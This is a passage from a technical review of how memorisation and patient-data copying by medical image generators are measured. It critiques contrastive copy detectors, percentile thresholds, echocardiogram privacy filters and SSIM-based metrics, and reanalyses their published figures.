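Packhäuser and colleagues needed pairs of scans labelled as the same patient or different patients. The copy detector needs no labels. Dar and colleagues take a batch of training images and make a second version of each, with changes such as a flip, a rotation or a slight shift in contrast. A network turns every image into an embedding, with 32 numbers for a 3D scan and 128 for an X-ray. It learns to pull the two versions of an image together and to push them away from all the other images in the batch, a method called *contrastive learning*. For an image with embedding e and an altered version with embedding e′, the loss is

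loss = −log [ exp(sim(e, e′)/T) / Σ exp(sim(e, eⱼ)/T) ]

The sum runs over every other embedding eⱼ in the batch, including e′. sim is the cosine similarity, and the constant T sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss approaches zero when e′ is much closer to e than any other embedding in the batch is.

Dar and colleagues compare two images by computing Pearson's correlation between the images' embeddings. This is the cosine similarity after subtracting each embedding's mean from its values. A correlation of 1 means that the values in the two embeddings rise and fall in exact proportion.

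This is meant to catch copies that pixel comparison would miss, since a slightly rotated copy can differ from its original at almost every pixel. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) supports this with simulated copies of CT slices. Pixel correlation reliably caught copies that kept the original layout, while an existing copy detector, also trained without labels, caught geometrically transformed ones too.

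The contrastive training does not use information about which scans belong to the same patient. The network's flags are therefore evidence only of near-copies, and it might well miss an image in which the generator reproduced a patient's ribcage in a new posture.

### The threshold rule

The detector gives a correlation for any two images. Dar and colleagues turn it into a verdict as follows:

1. For each training image, find the validation image with the highest correlation. Validation images are held-out images, so they cannot be copies.
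2. Take the 95th percentile of these correlations as the threshold τ.
3. For each training image, find the closest synthetic image. If their correlation reaches τ, count the training image as memorised.
4. Flag a synthetic image as a copy if its correlation with any training image reaches τ.

A synthetic image counts as a copy if it is closer to a training image than 95% of training images are to their nearest validation image from a different patient. By construction, 5% of training images have a validation image that close. A perfect generator that invented a new patient every time would therefore still appear to have memorised about 5% of its training set, provided it produced as many images as there were validation images. Only the excess over that rate is evidence of memorisation.

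A percentile has the advantage of adapting to the data. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to new data and got thresholds of 0.89 for lung CT and 0.46 for chest X-rays. A fixed threshold borrowed from elsewhere can be badly wrong. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) started with a threshold of 0.6, which earlier studies had suggested for varied photographs, but had to raise it to 0.85 because embryo images all look so similar.

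The percentile threshold also adapts to the detector. A detector that is poor at separating copies from lookalikes still calls about 5% of strangers copies, but it misses more of the actual copies. When Dar and colleagues retrained their X-ray detector with batches of 32 images instead of 64, the share of training images counted as memorised fell from 32.6% to 10.8%. They attribute such drops to small batches offering too few contrasting images. Batches of 128 gave 32.6% again, and changing the length of the embedding made little difference.

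### What the rule found

To check the threshold, Dar and colleagues drew 100 random training images for each setting, paired each with its closest synthetic image, and had a person label the pairs as copies or not. The table gives the detector's sensitivity (the share of copies it flags) and specificity (the share of non-copies it leaves unflagged).

| Data (training / validation images) | Generator | Training images memorised | Synthetic images flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
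|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT (242 / 58) | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% | 94.7% |
| Knee MRI (904 / 226) | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| | MONAI | 48.2% | 87.4% | 100% | 85.5% |
| Brain MRI (1,000 / 1,000) | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% | – | – |
| | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% | 80.6% | 94.3% |
| Chest X-ray (10,000 / 10,000) | MONAI | 32.6% | 54.5% | 83.3% | 94.2% |

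The headline averages weight these seven rows equally, so 3D generators trained on 1,000 scans or fewer carry six sevenths of the weight. Dar and colleagues excluded MedDiff's brain scans from the human check because the scans had severe artefacts.

The flagged share is higher than the memorised share because generators can copy the same training scan more than once. MONAI's 201 or so flagged coronary scans match about 98 training scans, roughly two copies each. In the study by Seyfarth and colleagues, 790 of 800 lung scans from one GAN were over the threshold, but they matched only five training scans. The GAN might have copied five patients repeatedly, but its scans did well on a measure of how much of the real data's variety they covered. I suspect from this pattern that the scans instead share some processing trait that draws their embeddings towards a few training scans.

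Two experts also graded a sample of the flagged copies. Each rejected six of the 50 X-rays as not being copies. The first expert rated 38 as copies with minor structural differences and 6 as exact copies apart from rotation, flipping or contrast; the second put 31 and 13 in those categories. The differences included missing small vessels and foreign objects. A copy might therefore lack a ring the patient had swallowed but keep the rest of the chest. This would make it harder to find by searching for rings, but it would still be a picture of that patient.

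Other evidence suggests that copying varies widely between types of scan. *RELICT-NI*, a study of replicas in synthetic brain imaging, used visual rating to class 90% of generated head CTs as replicas, but only 10% of generated MRI scans of the brain's arteries.

### When the two pools differ in size

The nominal 5% holds only if the synthetic pool is as large as the validation pool. The two pools were the same size for brain MRI and X-rays, but for knee MRI, Dar and colleagues set the threshold with 226 validation scans and then searched 904 synthetic ones, four times as many.

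Suppose that the generator had memorised nothing and that its scans resembled the training scans just as much as real strangers' scans do. The 904 synthetic scans then amount to four pools of 226, each with a 5% chance of a false match for a given training scan. If the four are independent, the pool-search formula puts the share of training scans that would count as memorised at

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

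The same calculation gives 19.3% for coronary CT, which has 242 synthetic and 58 validation scans. The flagged share has the same problem, because each synthetic knee scan is compared with 904 training scans.

The 18.5% figure is probably too high because the formula assumes that matches are independent. Some training scans resemble many other people's scans, and some resemble hardly anyone's. A larger pool mostly adds matches to the typical scans, which already had one, so the share of scans with at least one match grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

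Dar and colleagues ran a control that tests this. They compared synthetic images with real images the generator had never seen, so every match was false. For brain MRI, the share falsely labelled "memorised" rose from 1.2% with 500 synthetic scans to 4.6% with 2,000, close to the 4.7% that the formula predicts for a pool four times as large. For X-rays, it rose from 3.8% with 5,000 images to 9.5% with 20,000, well below the predicted 14.4%.

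The study reports this control only for the two datasets with equal pools, where it was least needed, but its GAN comparison serves as a rough control for the others. Radiologists found the 3D scans from CCE-GAN unrealistic, and most of its flagged scans had only a vague overall resemblance to the training scans. Even so, the rule counted 12.3% of the knee training scans as memorised, compared with 5.4% for coronary CT and 1.3% for brain MRI. The experts who graded flagged copies also rejected five of 25 for knee MRI but only one of 25 for coronary CT. Both comparisons suggest that the chance rate for knee MRI is well above 5%, and that the formula overstates the chance rate for coronary CT.

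### How much of the result survives

If chance matches account for a share c of the training images that the generator did not memorise, and m is the share that it did memorise, then the observed share is m + (1 − m)c. Solving for m gives

m = (observed − c) / (1 − c)

| Data | Chance rate c | Observed | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 19.3% (formula) | 41–44% | 26–30% |
| Knee MRI | 18.5% (formula) | 40–48% | 27–36% |
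| Brain MRI | 2.2% (control) | 25–31% | 23–29% |
| Chest X-ray | 5.9% (control) | 33% | 28% |

The average falls from 37.2% to about 29%. The same correction lowers the average share of flagged synthetic images only slightly, from 68.7% to about 66%. This correction is harsh because it uses the full formula where the pools were unequal and assumes that the detector never misses a real copy, although the human labels suggest that it misses some. Correcting the observed shares for both false flags and missed copies, using the human check, puts memorisation between 34% and 42% in all six settings with labels. However, each setting had only 100 pairs, and people can also mistake a lookalike for a copy. The control with unseen images is stronger evidence, because a generator cannot copy an image it was not trained on.

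The methods in the January 2025 preprint do not adjust for pool size. The version that Dar and colleagues published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2025 reports the same two headline averages, so those averages still include the extra chance matches.

An earlier study, *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues, 2023), used human judgement instead of the percentile to identify copies. It generated 1,000 coronary scans from a model trained on 242 scans, then used a simpler contrastive detector to find the synthetic scan closest to each training scan. Two people labelled every pair by consensus and judged that the generator had copied 59% of the training scans. For knee MRI, with 3,600 synthetic scans, they judged 33% of a sample of 150 pairs to be copies. This is lower than either later figure for knee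 MRI, despite the larger synthetic pool, which again suggests that the threshold may be too lenient there.

The evidence supports the main finding that these generators copied a substantial part of their training data, probably between a quarter and two fifths. A flag on a single image is weaker evidence of copying, particularly for knee MRI.

The mismatch matters more in later work. Seyfarth and colleagues list 39 validation scans for lung CT and generated 800 synthetic ones. If those 39 set the threshold, the formula gives a chance rate of up to 65%. The generators with the weakest image compression had between 129 and 271 of 800 training scans counted as memorised, and those with the strongest had between 301 and 454. The highest count, 454, is 57% of the training scans, which is below 65%, so the counts cannot establish that any of these generators memorised anything. They may still help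 rank the generators, because all were tested with the same threshold and pools.

### What makes a generator copy

Dar and colleagues varied the amount of training data in two ways. In one experiment, every generator made the same number of passes through its training set. In the other, every generator took the same number of training steps, so those with more data saw each image less often. For X-rays, the shares of training images counted as memorised were:

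| Training X-rays | 3,000 passes each | 100,000 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.7% | 54.7% (3,000 passes) |
| 10,000 | 33.2% | 11.2% (1,500 passes) |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 5.7% (750 passes) |

The pass counts in the last column follow from the first row, where the two experiments coincide. Halving the number of passes through the same 10,000 X-rays cut the share by two thirds. At 750 passes through 20,000 X-rays, the share was about the same as in the control for images that were not used to train the generator.

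The number of exposed patients can rise even as the share of patients exposed falls. With the number of passes through the training data held constant, the number of memorised X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,500 as the training set grew. In brain MRI, the number of memorised scans rose from 143 to 368, and the share of synthetic scans flagged as copies rose from 24.8% to 32.4%. Some of that last increase may be due to chance, because each synthetic scan had more training scans to match. A larger training set lowers the risk for each patient but does not necessarily reduce the number of copies in the released data.

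The number of training images at which copying stops varies between models. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) trained small diffusion models on tiny photographs and found that those trained on 100 or 200 images stored the whole set. With 500 images, a fifth of the output was copies, and with 1,000 the copying stopped. Dar and colleagues trained their medical image generators for much longer, and these were still copying with 10,000 training images.

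Training length seems to be the easiest of these factors to get wrong, because the usual quality measures don't reliably detect memorisation. In all four datasets, the number of memorised images rose as training continued. For X-rays, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones as a group, stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, but the main X-ray generator was trained for 200,000. When Seyfarth and colleagues added copies of real images to test sets, none of the general quality measures detected them reliably, while the contrastive detector found exact copies in both CT and X-rays.

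Their own X-ray generators were trained for only 400 passes through 10,000 images from the same collection. With 5,000 synthetic and 5,000 validation images, the rule should count about 500 training images as memorised by chance alone. The counts were 224 to 364 with the weakest compression and 499 to 714 with the strongest, so most of these generators show little or no excess, unlike the 32.6% that Dar and colleagues found. Generating half as many images explains some of the difference, since it lowers the share to 21.0% in Dar and colleagues' data. Shorter training probably explains much of the rest. A count near 500 could still include a few real copies.

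Data augmentation (randomly flipping and slightly rotating the training images) also reduced copying. For MONAI, the memorised share fell from 30.8% to 6.3% in brain MRI and from 48.2% to 27.1% in knee MRI, but only from 40.5% to 36.0% in coronary CT. The detector can still recognise copies that have been flipped or slightly rotated, so the drop is not just due to missed copies. In X-rays, the share fell to 5.6%, which is again no higher than the control. Dar and colleagues describe the remaining flagged X-rays as copies with structural changes, such as a missing wire, but at this rate many of them could be lookalikes. Augmentation also made some of the brain scans look unrealistic and MedDiff's knee scans very poor.

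Smaller networks usually copied less. In X-rays, the memorised share was 5.1% for a small diffusion network, 32.6% for the standard one and 30.9% for a large one. The share also jumped between the small and standard networks in knee and brain MRI. It did not in coronary CT, perhaps because 242 scans are few enough for even a small network to memorise. Seyfarth and colleagues also counted more copies with wider networks.

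The type of generator also matters, but Dar and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that latent diffusion models are more prone to memorisation than autoencoders and GANs. The GANs had low counts, although the 3D ones also failed to produce realistic scans. The best evidence for the conclusion comes from X-rays, where a GAN produced images of reasonable quality with only 3.2% of the training set counted as memorised. But the autoencoder-based generator, which pairs an autoencoder with a transformer, had higher memorised shares than either diffusion model in all three 3D datasets (49.6% for coronary CT, 58.3% for knee MRI and 40.2% for brain MRI). Its share was low only in X-rays, where its images were poor.

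## Retesting a privacy filter on chest X-rays

Reynaud, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *EchoNet-Synthetic*, decided which synthetic images were safe to release using the percentile rule that Dar and colleagues had used to measure how much a generator had copied. Their system produces echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the beating heart. One diffusion model generates a still image and a second model animates it. They filter only the still images, reasoning that a video made from a safe image will also be safe.

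The filter works as follows:

1. Train a patient-matching network on pairs of frames from real videos. Two frames from the same video count as a match, and two frames from different videos do not.
2. Turn each image into an embedding and compare images by the correlation between their embeddings.
3. Set the threshold τ by the 95th-percentile rule, using real training and validation videos.
4. Reject a synthetic image if its correlation with the first frame of any training video reaches τ.

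Reynaud and colleagues generated 100,000 heart images for each of three collections of echocardiograms. They rejected 11%, 37% and 27% of the images, and took these rates as a sign of limited memorisation. Their networks had a sensitivity above 99%. They concluded that the filter would "drastically reduce the risk of private data being present in the remaining samples", and described the released dataset as privacy-compliant.

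In the conference's published reviews of Reynaud and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected to the word "privacy" and proposed calling the filtering step a "memorization sanity check". Another thought the evaluation did not show that the filter worked. Reynaud and colleagues replied that they had taken their definition of privacy from Packhäuser and colleagues, and promised to add examples of rejected and accepted images.

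### The retest

Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, set three requirements for a privacy filter. It should be sensitive, flagging images that contain information from training patients, and specific, passing images of everyone else. It should also be consistent, so that its decisions do not depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training the filter.

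The retest used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and synthetic X-rays from RoentGen, a text-to-image generator trained on that collection. X-rays have no video frames, so the matching pairs were different X-rays of the same patient. The retest involved training two versions of the filter. The latent version works on compressed images, as the original filter does, and the pixel version works on the full images.

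They report an AUC of 0.9993 and a sensitivity of 99.1% on held-out pairs. They then ran the filter as a hospital would, comparing each image with the whole training pool. To test sensitivity, they took patients with several X-rays, put half of each patient's images in the pool and presented the other half as if they were synthetic. To test specificity, they presented X-rays of patients who were not in the training set.

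| X-rays presented to the filter | Compared with | Flagged, pixel version | Flagged, latent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of training patients | Whole training pool | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| New images of training patients | The right patient's images, best match | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| New images of training patients | The right patient's images, average correlation | 24.2% | 0.9% |
| Patients outside the training set | Whole training pool | 84.3% | 76.8% |

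The filter flags strangers about as often as training patients. The latent version even flags strangers slightly more often.

### How a near-perfect network can flag most strangers

The AUC of 0.9993 comes from a test that compares two X-rays at a time, but the filter compares each X-ray with a pool of thousands. This gives an X-ray from a patient outside the pool many more chances to resemble someone else's.

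Koeken and colleagues do not report the size of the pool, but suppose it holds 10,000 images. If a comparison between two strangers reaches the threshold 0.015% of the time, and comparisons are independent, the latent version will flag about 77% of strangers. It matches the right patient 8.7% of the time, roughly 600 times the rate at which it matches two strangers. This is consistent with a very high AUC, but with 10,000 strangers in the pool, false matches still far outnumber true ones.

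The table also shows that the latent version flagged 75.8% of the new images of training patients, but only 8.7% of all these new images were similar enough to the right patient to be flagged. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged images therefore matched only somebody else. Koeken and colleagues conclude that the high flagging rates come mainly from such false matches. That is true of the latent version but less so of the pixel version, for which about two thirds of the flagged images matched the right patient.

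Neither version of the filter protects patients much. If half the X-rays in a batch show training patients and half show patients outside the training set, the pixel version passes 11.5% of the first group and 15.7% of the second, so training patients make up 42% of the X-rays that pass. With the latent version, they make up 51%. This calculation uses real X-rays, and the results could differ for synthetic copies.

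Koeken and colleagues also argue that rejecting so many safe images would make a large synthetic dataset prohibitively expensive. I doubt cost is the main problem, because at these rates a hospital would have to generate four to six images for every one it kept, which may well be affordable. The bigger problem is that the extra work adds so little privacy.

### Why the 5% rule flagged about 80%

The filter probably flagged so many strangers because of the mismatch in pool sizes that also affected Dar and colleagues' results. The threshold comes from each training image's best match in the validation set, but the filter searches the training set, which is usually much larger. If the training set is 30 times as large, a 5% rate becomes 79% under the pool-search formula.

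Koeken and colleagues' description of this step is ambiguous and could also mean that they found the best training match for each validation image. The mismatch seems the better explanation, though, because a threshold set from those matches should flag about 5% of strangers unless the validation patients were unusual.

An auditor can correct the mismatch by comparing held-out images with the full training set and choosing the threshold that flags 5% of the held-out images. The filter may then miss nearly all same-patient pairs. In *LCMem*, Dombrowski and colleagues set thresholds this way for several detectors, including a contrastive matching network trained on patient labels. On MIMIC-CXR, this network had an AUC of 0.993 but found only 1.6% of same-patient pairs. Correcting the threshold is therefore not enough, because the network does not separate patients well enough for a search of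 this size.

*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes another way to choose a threshold, using repeated photographs of the same skin lesion in its training data as known matches. For each candidate threshold, the study calculates the share of flagged pairs that show the same lesion, the share of same-lesion pairs that are flagged, and the number of synthetic images that would be removed. The percentile rule does not check for missed matches.

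### The test with near-copies

A filter is mainly meant to stop a generator's copies of training images, and a new X-ray of the same patient is not such a copy. Koeken and colleagues therefore tried to produce near-copies by prompting RoentGen with the exact texts from its training data. They took the method from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which used training captions to make image generators reproduce training images.

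Of about 100,000 images produced this way, 8,656 matched the patient whose report had supplied the prompt. The filter flagged 7,881 of these, or 91%, and passed the other 775. Koeken and colleagues looked through the 775 and found many visibly similar pairs, some with distinctive details that could identify the patient. This is good evidence that the filter can pass a near-copy even when it has matched it to the right patient.

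It is much harder to say how often this happens. The filter flagged 91% of these images, but it also flagged 84.3% of X-rays from people it should have ignored in its pixel version and 76.8% in its latent version. Koeken and colleagues do not specify which version they used here, so the difference could be about 7 or 14 percentage points. Most of the 7,881 flags might have occurred even if the images had shown nobody in the training set.

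The 8,656 images may also miss some near-copies and include images that are not copies. Koeken and colleagues do not explain how they matched images to patients, but they seem to have used the filter's own closest match. If so, the count leaves out any near-copy that the filter attributed to the wrong patient, and the true detection rate could be lower than 91%. Images matched the right patient 8.7% of the time, far more often than chance would produce among thousands of patients, but some of these matches may not be copies. An image generated from a patient's report may resemble that patient's X-ray simply because it shows the same disease.

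Koeken and colleagues report a "substantial drop" in sensitivity for near-copies, but their numbers do not show one, since 91% is higher than the 88.5% and 75.8% for real X-rays of training patients. Sensitivity would have dropped if all 100,000 images were near-copies and the filter had found the right patient for only 8.7% of them. But nobody checked whether all the images were near-copies, and most of them probably were not. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* concentrated on images that appeared repeatedly in the training data, because these are orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised.

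A stronger test would start with prompts known to cause copying. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, found that the most memorised prompts in MIMIC-CXR contain traces of de-identification, the markers that replace private details in the reports. An auditor could generate images from these prompts and have people pick out the near-copies without seeing the filter's results. The share of these near-copies that the filter flagged would estimate its sensitivity, and the auditor could compare that share with the rate at which it flags strangers.

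### Ten filters with different seeds

For the consistency test, Koeken and colleagues trained ten filters that differed only in their random seed and ran them on the same 100,000 synthetic images. They give two conflicting sets of results for how often all ten agreed:

| | Version | All ten flagged | All ten passed | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Latent | 1,022 | 39,341 | 40.4% |
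| | Pixel | 21,453 | 7,534 | 29.0% |
| Second set | Latent | 193 | 12,924 | 13.1% |
| | Pixel | 30,730 | 1,332 | 32.1% |

The two sets appear in consecutive paragraphs and seem to describe the same experiment. Koeken and colleagues submitted the paper on 2 October 2025, and its version history listed no correction as of February 2026. Either way, at least one filter disagreed with the others on most of the images, so the seed can affect whether a hospital releases a particular image.

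The filters must still be using some of the same information about the images. All ten flagged the same hundreds of images and passed the same thousands of others, which would almost never happen if each filter flagged images independently at random. But the shared information could concern the image's style or quality rather than the patient's identity.

The filters agreed even less about which patient an image resembled. For 72,466 images in the latent version and 19,047 in the pixel version, no two filters chose the same patient. All ten pixel filters chose the same patient for only 110 images, and at most six latent filters agreed on any image. This is less worrying than the disagreement over flags, though Koeken and colleagues see it as a further failure. If a synthetic X-ray shows nobody in the training set, no patient is the right choice, and each filter will return a different lookalike.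 Finding out whether the disagreement matters would require repeating the test on confirmed copies. Even when all the filters chose the same patient, they often disagreed about whether to flag the image.

A cautious hospital could train ten filters and release only the images that all of them pass. In the pixel version, this would leave between 1.3% and 7.5% of the images, depending on which set of results is correct. Any copy that all ten filters miss would still be released.

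### What carries over to heart videos

Koeken and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and mostly kept the size of the reference set fixed. Their switch from videos to still images also changed the task. Two frames from one echocardiogram show the same heart moments apart, from nearly the same angle, whereas two X-rays of one patient may come from different visits, with different postures and diseases. The low rates for recognising the right patient, such as 8.7%, therefore do not measure how well the original filter would recognise a heart from its training videos.

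The false matches probably do carry over, because they depend on the sizes of the pools. The best evidence comes from a later system by the same lead author. Reynaud, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *EchoFlow*, give the exact formulas for the filter, which confirm that it searches the validation set when setting the threshold and the larger training set when checking synthetic images. They rejected about a third of the images for every collection and called this the memorisation rate. The pool-search formula predicts similar rates for a generator that has memorised nothing:

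| Collection | Training / validation videos | Predicted without memorisation | Rejected in *EchoFlow* | Rejected in *EchoNet-Synthetic* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 7,465 / 1,288 | 25.7% | 35.8% | 11.3% |
| EchoNet-Pediatric, four-chamber view | 2,580 / 336 | 32.6% | 33.0% | 37.1% |
| EchoNet-Pediatric, short-axis view | 3,559 / 448 | 33.5% | 33.2% | 27.5% |
| EchoNet-LVH | 9,508 / 1,076 | 36.4% | 35.6% | – |

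For three of the four collections, the prediction is within one percentage point of the *EchoFlow* result, though some of this agreement may be luck. Dar and colleagues' control showed that the formula tends to overstate chance matches, so a few of the rejected hearts could be real copies. But the rejection rates are not evidence of memorisation, or that the filter removed the right images.

Almost a year before the retest, three members of the original team, Dombrowski, Reynaud and Kainz (2024), had noticed that the rates were unstable. In *Uncovering Hidden Subspaces in Video Diffusion Models Using Re-Identification*, they retrained the filter and replaced the correlation with the matching network's own score. The share of flagged images fell to 7.3% for EchoNet-Dynamic and to 0.3% and 2.5% for the two pediatric views. They attributed the fall to the newly trained filter, warned that the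 method "may produce varied predictions for the same dataset" and called for a re-evaluation of the 5% threshold for ultrasound. They also seem to have set the threshold by comparing held-out videos with the full training set, which would remove the mismatch in pool sizes. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear how much each change contributed to the fall.

Reynaud and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to the retest. But two of the original filter's authors, Dombrowski and Kainz, cite it in the current version of *LCMem* and accept its main criticism. *LCMem* states that existing filters are "still limited in specificity and consistency" and often miss partial copies.

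## Structural similarity on brain scans

The networks in the last three sections learn what makes two images alike, so their mistakes are hard to explain. The Structural Similarity Index (SSIM) is a fixed formula that anyone can check by hand. Engineers designed it to measure how badly noise or compression has damaged a picture, but it can also detect copying, because a near-copy is in effect a slightly damaged training image. Its major weakness is that it compares images position by position.

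### The formula, and what a small shift does to it

SSIM compares a small patch of one image with the patch at the same position in the other:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, and the variances σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the pixels in each patch differ from that average. The covariance σ₁₂ is positive if the patches are bright and dark in the same places, and negative if one is bright where the other is dark. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero and are about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, according to *Understanding SSIM* (2020). The usual version slides a patch 11 pixels wide across the image and averages the results.

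Take a strip of eight pixels with the values 50, 50, 150, 150, 50, 50, 150, 150, like a row of narrow folds, and compare it with four others:

| Second strip | Pixel values | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50 50 150 150 50 50 150 150 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Brighter by 20 | 70 70 170 170 70 70 170 170 | 2,500 | 0.98 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 150 50 50 150 150 50 50 150 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Shifted by two pixels | 150 150 50 50 150 150 50 50 | −2,500 | −0.98 |

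The shifted strips show the same folds, but a one-pixel shift removes nearly all the measured similarity and a two-pixel shift makes the strips score as opposites. The effect is milder in real images because they also contain broader shapes. Wang and Simoncelli (2005), in *Translation Insensitive Image Similarity in Complex Wavelet Domain*, measured it on a photograph. A small sideways shift lowered SSIM to 0.40, further than blurring (0.64) or heavy compression (0.58), while a change in overall brightness left it at 0.99. Their variant of SSIM, which compares wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, gave the shifted photograph 0.93, but it tolerates only small movements.

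The formula also gives odd results in dark areas. Two black patches score 1, so the empty background around a brain raises the average for any two scans. But if one background has a grey level of 2 instead of 0, the score there drops to 0.62, even though *Understanding SSIM* describes this difference as hard to see. An SSIM of 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning, and an auditor needs labelled pairs of scans to set a threshold for copying.

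### Training a network to predict SSIM

Brain scans can be aligned before the comparison, but aligning every synthetic image with every training image is slow. In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues get around this with DeepSSIM++, an improved version of the DeepSSIM score from *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*. They train it as follows:

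1. Take a real slice and a synthetic slice. Rotate and shift the synthetic one until it lines up with the real one, standardise the brightness of both, and compute their SSIM.
2. Go back to the unaligned slices and alter each at random, for example by flipping, rotating, shifting or zooming it, changing its contrast or adding noise.
3. Let a network turn each altered slice into an embedding of 256 numbers.
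4. Adjust the network so that the cosine similarity of the two embeddings moves closer to the SSIM from the first step.

The loss is the average of

(cosine similarity of the embeddings − SSIM of the aligned slices)²

The network receives misaligned images and predicts the score they would have after alignment, so an auditor can skip the alignment. Unlike a contrastive detector, the network learns degrees of similarity. On validation pairs, its predictions were off by about 0.03 on average.

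It is also much faster than SSIM. It made about 200 million comparisons in five seconds, while SSIM took 90 minutes on a graphics card and nearly 48 hours with the simplest program.

### A generator pushed to copy

Scardace and colleagues needed a generator that produced many copies to detect. They took the central slice from each of 2,583 brain MRI scans in two public collections and trained a latent diffusion model on 2,195 of these slices. To encourage memorisation, they put up to 15 copies of each slice in the training set, trained for longer than usual, and gave every slice a unique caption containing its image and subject numbers. They then used each caption to generate 30 images, 65,850 in all.

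That makes 144.5 million possible pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. For the test, they chose four synthetic images for each training slice. Two were picked at random, and two had the highest scores on FSIM, a different similarity measure, so that the choice would not favour a network trained to predict SSIM. Three expert observers labelled the resulting 8,780 pairs. The class sizes in this table are estimates from the precision and recall figures in the study:

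| Class | What the observers looked for | DeepSSIM++ score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Every anatomical structure matches; only artefacts such as blur differ | 0.92 or more | about 385 |
| Near-duplicate | The anatomy is recognisably the same, but one or more places deviate | between 0.76 and 0.92 | about 2,140 |
| Unrelated | No meaningful correspondence | 0.76 or less | about 6,250 |

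Random pairs will almost never be duplicates, so nearly all of the 2,525 duplicates must come from the two FSIM choices per slice. At least 57% of the training slices therefore had a duplicate of some kind. That rate would be alarming in an ordinary generator, but the researchers set out to cause copying. The study tests how well the detector works, and its data cannot show how often generators normally copy.

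### How firm are the labels?

The observers agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The few disagreements were between neighbouring classes. Observers can agree this closely even when a different definition would be more useful. In the original study, *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, three experts labelled 13,170 pairs, also half chosen by FSIM and half at random. The same kind of estimate put duplicates at about 23% of those pairs, compared with 4% exact duplicates under the new definitions. The stricter wording presumably explains most of the drop.

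The change matters for the cut-offs. The original DeepSSIM used 0.6 and 0.85. With the new labels, these cut-offs give it a macro F1 of 41%, compared with 68% after retuning. (F1 combines the share of a class that a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and macro F1 is the plain average over the three classes.)

Planting known copies in the test data avoids the need for human judgement. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) replaced some test slices with training slices, so they knew in advance which were copies. Their score, which compares embeddings from a network trained on MRI scans, detected unaltered and noisy copies with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC fell to 0.87 when they rotated the copies by 3 degrees and to 0.76 at 5 degrees. However, planted copies contain only the changes that the auditor thought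 to make. A generator may also get part of the anatomy wrong, and people still have to decide whether such images count as copies.

Scardace and colleagues do not make clear which data they used to choose the cut-offs of 0.76 and 0.92. They report searching all cut-offs in steps of 0.01, but mention the validation set only when describing how they tuned the rival methods. They describe human labels only for the test pairs. If they tuned the cut-offs on those pairs, the accuracy figures are somewhat too high. The training and test sets also share images, because the researchers kept only the pairs separate. The network may therefore have seen a test slice many times during training, paired with other images.

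Small errors in the two cut-offs matter. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both cut-offs, macro F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. They rightly stress that the score did not collapse suddenly, but 0.05 is less than a third of the distance between the cut-offs. They expect a new dataset to need new cut-offs.

### Accuracy with and without alignment

Scardace and colleagues tested each method twice, first on aligned pairs and then after randomly flipping the images, rotating them slightly and changing their contrast. The last two columns give the share of exact duplicates found when 5% of all other pairs are wrongly flagged, so these figures do not depend on a chosen cut-off.

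| Method | Macro F1, aligned | Macro F1, perturbed | Exact duplicates found, aligned | Exact duplicates found, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SSIM | 93.9% | 29.5% | 100% | 11.7% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 84.8% | 81.4% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Pixel distance | 81.6% | 31.1% | 90.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSSIM | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Copy detector trained on photographs | 66.2% | 41.8% | 54.0% | 27.5% |
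| SemDeDup, a tool for removing duplicates from training data | 29.5% | 36.4% | 24.9% | 65.9% |
| Contrastive detector of Dar and colleagues | 28.9% | 28.6% | 23.1% | 14.5% |

Plain SSIM is clearly the most accurate metric on aligned images but is nearly useless on unaligned ones. DeepSSIM++ is less accurate than SSIM when the images are aligned, but its accuracy barely drops when they are not. However, the test used the same kinds of perturbation that DeepSSIM++ was trained on, so it does not show how the metric would handle an unfamiliar distortion, such as a slightly warped brain.

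The contrastive detector scored poorly partly because the scoring includes a near-duplicate class that the detector lacks, which limits its macro F1 to 67%. But it also found few exact duplicates, although Dar and colleagues had measured a sensitivity of over 80% on their own data. Scardace and colleagues retrained the detector with the official code and do not explain the difference.

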